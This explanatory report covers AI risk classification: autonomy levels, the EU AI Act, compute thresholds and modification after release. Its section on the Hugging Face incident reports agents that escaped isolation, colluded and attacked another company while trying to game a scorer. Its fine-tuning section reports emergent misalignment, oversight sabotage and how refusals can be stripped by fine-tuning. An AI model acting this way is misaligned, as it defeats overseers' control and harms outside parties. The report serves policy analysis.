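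If the software made a serious mistake with 3% of patients, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none among the first 100. A first stage with no serious mistakes is therefore reasonable evidence that the rate is below 3%. After 500 cases without one, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 0.6%, or one patient in 167. That may be good enough for acne cream, but this kind of testing would be useless for a system whose rare mistake could kill thousands of people, because nobody could accept even one such mistake in order to learn how often they happen.

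These figures hold only if the physician notices every mistake. A related Utah pilot, with the company Legion, measures safety by how often physicians agree with the software. For the first 250 requests, physicians review each decision before the prescription goes out, and the Utah Department of Commerce requires agreement in more than 98% of cases. For the next 1,000, they review afterwards, and the requirement rises to more than 99%. That allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. If physicians see the software's decision before making their own, automation bias could raise the agreement rate without making anyone safer. Having them decide first and then comparing the answers would be a better test.

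Sampling catches problems late. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that in an earlier pilot with the company Doctronic, physicians check the first 250 prescription renewals in each class of drug and then a random sample of about 10%. If the software then starts making a new kind of mistake, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the first k mistakes is 1 − 0.9^k. That chance reaches 90% only after 22 patients have received the wrong prescription.

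Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter in April asking the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. They warned that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years. Each renewal might follow the rules, so a reviewer who checks only for that could miss the problem. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects to the staged design, in which human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

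Utah relies on more than review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm from the AI's outputs, and it runs for only twelve months. Liability gives the company a reason to find mistakes even when no physician is checking, though it works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for.

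### Personal agents

A personal agent such as OpenAI's Dots has a wider range of tasks than Nolla's software, and its supervisor is usually an ordinary customer.

No single level describes a Dot, because its autonomy varies with the action:

- It reads the user's connected apps in the background without being told to, but only with tools that cannot change anything, according to Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*.
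- It can prepare an email or an invoice by itself. In one of OpenAI's examples, a Dot noticed that its user had forgotten to bill a client, wrote the invoice and sent it once he approved.
- For a purchase through ChatGPT Wallet, the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and confirms with a check such as a fingerprint, as Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, explains.

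This arrangement is sensible because it puts the most supervision where a mistake would do the most harm. The background reading, like the calculator program, combines high autonomy with few powers. For purchases, the Dot has greater powers and the user acts as approver. A Dot working unattended is still not at level 5, because the user can redirect or pause it.

The arrangement can change, however. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says users choose what a Dot can do on its own, so two customers with the same product may have agents with different levels of autonomy. OpenAI also expects users to delegate more over time, according to Steele. A regulator who classified Dots by their autonomy in late 2026 might have to reclassify them after the next update.

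Approval by a customer also has the weaknesses that the experiments found in doctors. A fingerprint proves who approved a purchase but doesn't show whether they read the details. Suppose a Dot makes 30 requests a day, or about 11,000 a year, and one in 1,000 is harmful. The user has to notice about 11 harmful requests a year, with no medical board or weekly audit to find the ones they miss. Users might check more carefully if there were fewer requests, but then somebody has to decide in advance which actions are consequential enough to need approval. Feng and colleagues regard that as an open problem.

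A coding assistant's level also varies. It works at level 1 when it completes a line for a programmer, and at level 4 when it spends an hour repairing a program and stops only for permission to install something. The protein-structure predictor and the drug-discovery generator run only when a scientist asks and leave every later step to the scientist, so they belong at level 1, if they belong on the scale at all.

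### When the supervisor is the attacker

The generator is at the bottom of the scale, but the scale doesn't account for what its users intend. The researchers who used such a generator to search for poisons in 2022 were in control throughout. They set the task, ran the program and decided what to do with the results. If they had wanted to hurt people, supervising the program more closely would only have helped them get the results they asked for.

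A user's approval protects against a system that does something the user doesn't want, but not against a user who wants something terrible. California's SB 53 has the same gap, because its clause on cyberattacks seems to leave out attacks that a criminal closely supervises.

Approval can prevent misuse if it comes from someone other than the user. In the first stage of the Nolla pilot, a patient who lies to get a drug still needs a physician's approval, just as a bank may require a second employee to approve a large transfer. An AI company can provide a similar check by blocking dangerous requests or verifying who its customers are. But the five levels are based only on the user's involvement, so a system that obeys its user at every step ranks as less autonomous than one that can refuse.

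## Where and how a system is used

Whether a person's approval prevents a disaster may depend on who gives it and what the system can access. This is a reason to classify AI by its setting as well as its design. A model that calculates drug doses is harmless in a classroom exercise, but it could kill patients if a hospital let it control their drug pumps.

The argument for this approach is that no program causes a catastrophe by itself. A catastrophe happens only if a machine or person acts on the program's output, nobody stops the action in time, and the people it threatens are poorly protected. Tests of the model alone reveal little about these conditions. The main objection is that the setting can change suddenly or turn out to differ from the one the developer expected.

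### The parts of a setting

Such a setting is called a "deployment context", and it has five parts. Access is what the system can reach, such as tools, networks and money. Users are the people who give it instructions. Safeguards are the checks around the system, such as filters, approval steps and monitoring. Scale is the number of copies running. Defences are whatever protects people who might be harmed, such as up-to-date software, backups or vaccines.

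Suppose a hospital uses a model to find and repair flaws in its computer network. At first, the worst likely result is that the appointment system fails for an hour. Each row of this table changes one part of the setting.

| Part | At first | After the change | Worst likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Office computers | Also the drug pumps | A faulty command kills patients |
| Users | The hospital's security engineer | A criminal with the engineer's password | The criminal shuts down the network and demands a ransom |
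| Safeguards | The engineer approves every repair | The model makes repairs without asking | A bad repair spreads before anyone notices it |
| Scale | One hospital | 5,000 hospitals | The same bad repair hits all of them in one night |
| Defences | Tested backups | No backups | The failure lasts for weeks |

The model is equally capable in every row. If it has access to the pumps, one mistake might kill or injure more than 50 people, the threshold in California's definition of a catastrophic risk. If 5,000 hospitals use it, a loss of just over $200,000 at each would exceed the definition's $1 billion threshold. The parts also affect one another. For example, the criminal can use the stolen password to approve repairs, so changing the user also removes a safeguard.

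Adding copies is most dangerous when they can all fail together. If the model has a one in 10,000 chance of a serious mistake at each hospital each night, and the mistakes are independent, 5,000 hospitals will have one such mistake about every two nights, and neighbouring hospitals can take the patients. But if the mistakes always have a common cause, such as a faulty update, all 5,000 hospitals will fail on one night in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. The average number of failures is the same, but failing together could leave a whole country without working hospitals.

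### How the EU classifies by use

The European Union's AI Act, the best-known law that classifies AI by its use, regulates AI systems by the risks they pose but general-purpose models by their capabilities (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025). Companies may sell systems the Act calls "high-risk", but they must manage the risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible.

A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. Under Article 6(1), it is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent check before sale. Software in a medical device can qualify. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if it has a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice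 and elections.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, classify a system by the use its provider intends, as shown in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider can't avoid a high-risk classification by forbidding a use in its terms of service while promoting that use in its marketing. If it presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk.

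A personal agent such as Dots might therefore be high-risk because a small business could use it to rank job applicants, unless OpenAI clearly rules out that use. The hacking ability of the model behind it would not affect this classification. A coding assistant that only helps someone write software has no listed use. The protein-structure predictor and the drug-discovery generator have none either, and the Act also exempts systems made solely for scientific research.

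Adding a human reviewer doesn't change a system's class under European rules. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission's view that human involvement "has no effect on the classification", because it can't change the system's purpose. American law takes nearly the opposite approach to clinical software, which can avoid regulation as a medical device if a professional can review its reasoning. Under the European rule, officials don't have to judge whether reviewers pay attention, but a carefully supervised system and a neglected one fall in the same class.

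### The exemption for supporting tasks

Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it doesn't materially influence a decision. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, gives four conditions, any one of which is enough. Recruitment is a listed use, so software for recruiters can illustrate them:

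- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications into folders by job title.
- It improves the result of work a person has already finished, such as the wording of a recruiter's report.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. It might point out that this year's shortlist differs from previous ones.
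- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating applications before a recruiter reads them.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. In EU law, profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their performance at work. If the program that sorts applications also predicted which applicants would do well in the job, it would be high-risk even if recruiters used the prediction only to decide whose application to read first.

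The exemption is much narrower than the ordinary idea of an assistive system. Software that recommends a candidate and leaves the decision to a recruiter is assistive, but it would usually be high-risk under the Act because the recommendation influences the decision.

A provider might try to qualify for the exemption by dividing one hiring agent into ten components, each with a narrow task. The Commission's draft guidelines address this. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the exemption doesn't apply to part of a larger system, including an agentic one, if the parts' joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. The law firm Freshfields adds that a component can stay outside the high-risk class only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't contribute to the high-risk purpose. This is a sensible answer to the problem with Drexler's AI services, where many bounded services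 can together form a general agent.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which left the four conditions and the rule on profiling unchanged. A provider that relies on the exemption must still document its reasons and register the system, although the registration form is now shorter. The amendments also narrow the term "safety component" to exclude features that only provide convenience or better performance, unless their failure would endanger health or safety.

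The biggest change postpones the rules for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, therefore, the high-risk class exists in law, but its main duties don't yet apply. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) notes that the delay doesn't affect the Act's prohibitions or its duties for general-purpose models.

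### Catastrophes outside the list

A list of intended uses misses most deliberate misuse, because companies don't market their software for harmful purposes such as making poisons. Providers of high-risk systems have to consider foreseeable misuse, but the possibility of misuse doesn't make a system high-risk. The drug-discovery generator would therefore not be classified as high-risk.

Loss of control could also begin before a company has a product to classify. The Act mostly doesn't apply to research and testing before release, and it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

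When the Commission adds uses to the list, it must consider how severe and reversible the harm could be, how autonomously the system acts and how widely people use it. These criteria would suit catastrophic risks well, but the Commission can only add uses within the eight existing areas, none of which covers designing weapons.

The separate rules for general-purpose models cover some of the remaining risks, partly through a threshold for training compute, but they don't cover a specialised model such as the generator. The Act's high-risk list is mainly meant to protect people from things like unfair hiring and unsafe products.

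One of the 2026 amendments shows that a law can consider more of the setting. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell a system meant to create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a system with another purpose if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lacks adequate safeguards. One company could therefore legally sell an image generator with adequate safeguards while another broke the law by selling the same generator without them. Legislators could write a similar rule for software that designs toxic molecules, but officials would find it harder to check whether the safeguards worked.

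### The false alarm of 1983

Very simple software can be dangerous in the wrong setting. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The system used satellites to detect the bright exhaust of rising missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and he reported a false alarm. The satellites had apparently picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds instead.

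Petrov later explained that a real attack would probably have involved far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar had detected nothing.

This software was about as safe as software can be by the criteria of agency, generality, capability and autonomy. It would have given the same alarm whatever the consequences, it did only one job, and it left every decision to people. But the people who relied on it commanded thousands of nuclear weapons and would have had less than half an hour to respond to a real attack. They were also unusually suspicious of the United States at the time, three weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board.

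Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, and the Soviet leaders might have waited for radar to confirm the attack, so nobody knows how close the world came to nuclear war.

Some invented numbers show why doubting the alarm was reasonable. Suppose the chance of a real attack in any year is one in 1,000, the system detects 99% of real attacks, and it gives one false alarm a year. Then the chance that a particular alarm is real is about

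0.00099 / (1 + 0.00099) ≈ 0.1%.

If engineers reduce false alarms to one a century, the chance that an alarm is real rises to 0.00099 / (0.01 + 0.00099), or about 9%. Ten out of eleven alarms would still be false, but officers who had never seen a false alarm might be much more likely to believe one. A more accurate system could therefore be more dangerous in the same setting.

Several governments have since promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. These political statements are not legally enforceable.

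The Soviet system already left the decision to people in 1983, so a promise that only people will decide wouldn't have changed anything. The American wording is better because it also covers the information that reaches the president. But an officer who relays a false alarm would still meet its requirement for a human in the loop. Independent sensors and more time to decide would help more, because they give that officer a way to find the error.

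### The break-in at Hugging Face

Unlike the Soviet officers, OpenAI was wrong about the setting its software was in. In July 2026, it launched tens of thousands of AI agents to attempt hacking exercises and meant each agent to work in isolation, but hundreds of them ended up attacking Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models.

Three outside investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI to find out what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

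No person told the agents to attack. An unintended fault had made some of the exercises impossible, and agents that received these began looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer, which led to the attack. METR concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers, and that they joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

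OpenAI intended to run a large number of separate tests, each with one agent and a practice target, but a group of agents could reach another company's computers. Access, safeguards and scale all differed from the plan, although the models were the same.

Contact between agents also made the number of copies matter more. When 1,200 agents work separately, each has to repeat the others' mistakes. These agents shared what they learned, and some ran experiments that could have made them fail their own exercises but gave the group useful information. This let them do things that no single agent could have done, so testing one agent would have underestimated the danger.

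METR's figures are approximate because the investigators did not have records of all the activity and relied heavily on AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators say they noted every redaction that was important to their conclusions. These limits cast little doubt on the basic finding that the isolation failed.

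The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that agents at Anthropic had also escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

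An intended setting is weak evidence that a system is safe. Assessors can classify a system by what would happen if its most important safeguard failed. For a very capable model, this brings the assessment much closer to one based on capability alone. It barely changes the assessment of a protein-structure predictor, which would still only predict structures if it escaped its test environment.

### Danger relative to defences

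The harm an attack does also depends on how well its targets protect themselves. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. But it also found that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

The attackers exploited only known weaknesses. They used software designed to help organisations test their own security, together with cheap open models or resold access to commercial ones. Their attacks were faster, cheaper and more thorough than attacks made without such tools, but also easy to detect. The NCSC warned that attacks might become harder to detect if future tools are built for stealth.

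AI can greatly increase the number of victims without giving attackers any new ability. Suppose 2,000 of a country's 10,000 large organisations have failed to install an important update. A gang working by hand has time to attack 200 of them, while a gang with AI agents can attack all 2,000. If all but 100 of the organisations install the update, the second gang has at most 100 victims, even though its AI is as good as before. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, made a similar point when he said that attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a scale that was once unimaginable (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

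The NCSC's finding is reassuring about ordinary criminals, but less so about the most capable models. The attacks it describes mostly used cheap tools against neglected systems, whereas OpenAI's strongest models have taken over a hardened network in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. The NCSC's own *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published in December, warns that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

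Preventable attacks still happen. Many organisations don't install updates promptly, and some can't because they depend on old equipment. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders at first, because autonomous defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

Defences differ even more between kinds of harm. An organisation can often install a software update within a day, but developing a vaccine and giving it to a whole population takes months at best. The same increase in an attacker's chance of success is therefore likely to be more dangerous in biology than in computing.

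## Changes after release

Even if a system's setting and its targets' defences stay the same, people can make it more dangerous after release by training it further, connecting it to new tools, giving it more time to work on each problem, or removing its safeguards. A model that a regulator correctly classified as harmless in March could be dangerous by September without anyone training a new one from scratch.

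### Getting more out of a finished model

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to measure how much such changes add. Improvements on different tests are hard to compare, since five more points in mathematics may mean more or less than five more points in history. They therefore asked how much extra training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) would have produced the same improvement. If an improved model trained with compute C does as well as an ordinary model trained with compute C′, then

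compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

One of their examples is Toolformer, a small language model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. On those tests, the fine-tuning therefore improved the model as much as increasing its training compute more than 20-fold would have. The fine-tuning used only about 0.1% as much compute as the original training. If cost is proportional to compute, a developer who had spent $1,000 on training could spend one more dollar on fine-tuning and get an improvement that would otherwise have cost over $19,000.

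This doesn't mean Toolformer matched GPT-3 overall. A calculator helps only with sums, while a larger training run improves almost everything. Davidson and colleagues also relied on other researchers' published scores, had little confidence in any single estimate, and didn't know how far the gains would add up when combined.

Scaffolds and extra computation can improve a model without changing its weights. In the same review, a scaffold in which copies of a model divided up the work had a gain of more than 10 on a programming test, but cost about 80 times as much to run. Another method, which generated 100 solutions to each mathematics problem and used a trained checker to pick the best, had a gain of more than 26 but cost 200 times as much to run. That would be expensive for a company with millions of customers, but one person with one important question might pay two dollars instead of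 one cent.

Later research measured the same effect in reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps before answering. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025 by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much training compute to match o1. Across several tests and models, the central estimate was about 10 times as much, with a range from 1 to 100 times. The reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the compute.

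Data from Anthropic's models suggested that the training and the longer thinking time contributed about equally. Their effects multiply, so a tenfold total gain would mean a little over threefold from each. These estimates depend on guesses about which older model each reasoning model came from. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement.

More computation at the time of use can't fully replace training. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that models without reasoning training reached a plateau and didn't match reasoning models even with ten times as much computation. Reasoning training can also make up for a large difference in size. In *Scale or Reason?* (2025), a model with 3 billion parameters (weights) and reasoning training scored 55.4 on mathematics, against 53.7 for an ordinary model with 14 billion.

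In 2026 further training also produced a large increase in hacking ability. The developer Z.ai writes in *GLM-5.3*, its description of the model, that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from later training. GLM-5.3 exploited 105 of the 869 software flaws in a test with a two-hour limit on each, and GLM-5.2 exploited 29. Z.ai wrote that this ability "developed faster than we expected". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while security partners evaluated the model.

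So an assessment of GLM-5.2 would have underestimated what its base model could become. A hobbyist may not have been able to make the same improvement, since Z.ai has a large research team and the chips to train such models.

### Side effects of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects the new training data didn't cover. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw. They then asked the model about unrelated subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of questions, it gave malicious or otherwise alarming answers about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did.

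*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes control experiments in which researchers presented nearly identical flawed code as material for a security course. The broad change largely disappeared, which showed that the flawed code alone wasn't the cause. In this version, the assistant no longer appeared to be deceiving the user.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect with bad advice about health, law, money and several other subjects. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o was asked for quick ways to make money, and its suggestions included robbing a bank. Training on correct advice did not have this effect.

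They attribute this to the pretraining text, which is by and about all sorts of people, including villains. They found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o, which they call a "toxic persona", and it became stronger in every misaligned model they examined. Artificially strengthening the pattern made the original model malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Fine-tuning on bad answers thus seems to make the model imitate a bad character in general, rather than teach it one bad habit.

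Later experiments support this explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking a small group of such patterns during fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced the patterns to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages didn't reliably make models malicious, but fine-tuning on questions and answers with the same content did.

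Wang and colleagues suppressed the damage completely with only about 200 good examples. However, *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which later harmless training only hid the problem. The models passed general tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original bad training data. A company that repaired its coding assistant this way might need to test it on the same kind of code that caused the problem.

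Emergent misalignment doesn't make a model more capable, and few companies would deliberately train an assistant on thousands of bad answers. Wang and colleagues saw a milder effect in a more realistic case. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. The worry is that a company could accidentally change how a very capable assistant behaves in an area that nobody thought to check again.

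### Public weights and the time they leave

A company that keeps its model's weights private can monitor customers, block requests, ban accounts and withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it loses these options permanently, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute.

The model's trained refusals remain, but users can remove them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) write in *Deep Ignorance* that at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind. Fine-tuning can also undo them by accident. They tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful material, and found that it quickly stopped working after they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text.

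How much this matters depends on how good the public models are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had come out in those 29 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

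Open models are further behind closed ones at hacking. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. AISI had found a lag of four to seven months for the leading open models it tested earlier in the year, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of about four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen.

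These lags limit what a restriction on closed models can achieve by itself. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability on 1 January, and the government immediately bars companies from offering it to the public. With a lag of six and a half months, anyone will be able to download a model with the same ability by mid-July. After that, the restriction stops only people who can't or won't use the open model.

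A six-month lag may still be useful. AISI describes it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses. This makes sense for software, but six months would rarely be long enough to develop a new vaccine. The lag might also grow under a restriction, because developers of open models would have fewer closed models to learn from. Extending the restriction to open weights would cover open models in the United States, but an American law would have little power over Moonshot or Z.ai.

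An open model can also do harm while it is behind the most capable models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

### Knowledge left out before training

The best evidence that some limits survive alteration comes from removing hazardous material before training. O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, after filtering out biology text that could help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training text. A more selective version sent those documents to a second program for review. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

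The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of a test about hazardous biology, but did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text. The models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier safeguards.

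Filtering probably lasts longer because a filtered model never learned the material. An attacker has to find the material and train the model on it, instead of only undoing a refusal.

But ten thousand steps is not many. The attack took 17 hours on two specialised chips, which would cost about $100 to rent at $3 an hour each. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker could cheaply continue for longer, and think that getting good data would be the greater obstacle. The dataset they used, together with its tests, cost its makers more than $200,000. They also studied only small models and multiple-choice questions, so the results may not hold for a frontier model that can work out facts it never read.

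Filtering also fails when someone gives the model a source of the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models could use it. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text. A model with a search tool might therefore recover much of what its developer had filtered out. The researchers point out that such a model may give a person little extra help, since they could use the same search tool directly. That is less reassuring if the material is hard to understand, because language models are good at explaining difficult text.

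Filtering works for facts, but it seems to work poorly for tendencies such as producing abusive text, which don't depend on a small set of documents.

### What "easily modified" could mean

A law that covers only what a system can do on the day of its release will miss most of these changes. The American bill to ban superintelligence is meant to avoid this by including systems that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden abilities, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. But almost any model can become almost anything if "modified" includes retraining it from scratch.

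The phrase "easily modified" would be precise if it meant that a person with a stated level of skill could give a system some ability within a stated budget and period. The modifications described so far differ widely in the skill, money and time they require.

| Modification | Cost | Skill | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the toxicity penalty in a drug-discovery generator | Almost nothing | Familiarity with the software | Under six hours, including the search |
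| Removing refusals from a small open-weight model | A few dollars of computing | Ability to fine-tune a model | About half an hour for 300 steps |
| Restoring the filtered knowledge in O'Brien and colleagues' models | More than $100 of computing, plus specialist data | Fine-tuning and biology | More than 17 hours, plus the time to collect data |
| Turning GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3 | Unknown, probably large | An AI company's research team | About two months between releases |

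If "easily modified" means that one science graduate could do it with $10,000 and a month, the generator and the open-weight model would count, GLM-5.2 almost certainly wouldn't, and it's unclear whether the filtered models would. If the standard is a government with $10 million and a year, all four might count. Anthropic's policy on weapons distinguishes between people with basic training and a well-funded team of experts, and a law could make the same distinction for modification.

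The budget should be a sum of money rather than a share of the original training cost. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4's training compute cost about $50 million. One percent of that is $500,000, which most individuals can't afford but a criminal organisation might be able to. If a model cost $50,000 to train, that sum would pay for training ten new ones, so nobody would need to modify the original.

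The standard must also specify what access the person starts with. Users of a closed coding assistant or a personal agent such as Dots can change the prompts, tools and scaffold, but not the weights. The developers of these systems can change everything, so a law that counted what developers can do would cover far more systems. Someone who stole the weights would be in nearly the same position as someone who downloaded an open-weight model, which is a reason to consider how well a company protects its weights.

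A regulator could test a system by giving a team the stated budget and time and asking it to produce the forbidden ability. As with other elicitation, a failure would leave some doubt about whether the ability could be produced. The result would also go out of date as people published better methods and data. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", with protections starting somewhat below the level of capability considered dangerous. A larger buffer would allow for more improvement after release but would also restrict more models that nobody ever makes dangerous.

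## Training compute and model loss as measures of danger

Finding out what a skilled team could do with a model takes weeks, and the team can't start until the model exists. Regulators therefore look for proxies that are easier to measure. American and European laws use training compute. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed another measure, perplexity or loss, which describes how well a model predicts text. A developer can estimate compute before training begins and measure loss before any customer uses the model.

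### Counting the calculations

For every token of training text, a language model does about one multiplication and one addition with each of its parameters. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations again. That makes two plus four operations for each parameter and token, so

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A model with 400 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens needs 6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 2.4 × 10^25 operations to train. If a specialised chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 chips will take about 70 days. At $3 an hour for each chip, that costs about $50 million. Developers plan projects of this size, so they know roughly how much compute training will use before it starts. The owner of the data centre could check their figure from the number of chips used and the length of the run.

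Outsiders have a harder time calculating training compute, because many companies keep the size of their models secret. Epoch AI estimates that training the Chinese model GLM-4 took 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Its developer had disclosed that it used ten trillion training tokens, but the figure of 200 billion parameters was a guess. If the true number were 150 billion, the total would be 9 × 10^24, which is below the 10^25 threshold in European law.

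### The legal lines

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and so does New York's RAISE Act, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet. The developer of the model with 400 billion parameters would have extra duties in Europe, but the model would not count as a frontier model in California.

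Biological models fall well below both thresholds. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the formula, training took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, less than a quarter of the European threshold and about a forty-fifth of the Californian one. The European threshold wouldn't apply to Evo 2 anyway, since it is not a general-purpose model.

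An executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 set a separate, lower reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2 would have exceeded it more than twentyfold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The lower threshold made sense because a model trained only on genomes uses none of its training on other subjects and may become hazardous with much less compute. But the threshold still used size as the measure of biological danger, even though a small program can propose poisons.

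### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but argue that it works better than the alternatives as a first filter because it rises with capability, is easy to calculate, is known early and can be checked by outsiders. They propose examining models above the threshold more closely and basing the choice of protections on the results.

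Suppose developers train 1,000 models in a year, a thorough examination costs $1 million, and only 20 models exceed the threshold. Examining those 20 costs $20 million, instead of $1 billion for all 1,000. If 15 of them prove harmless, their developers have lost some time and money, whereas under a ban at the same threshold they would have lost the models. So a threshold that works tolerably well for choosing which models to examine could be a bad basis for a ban.

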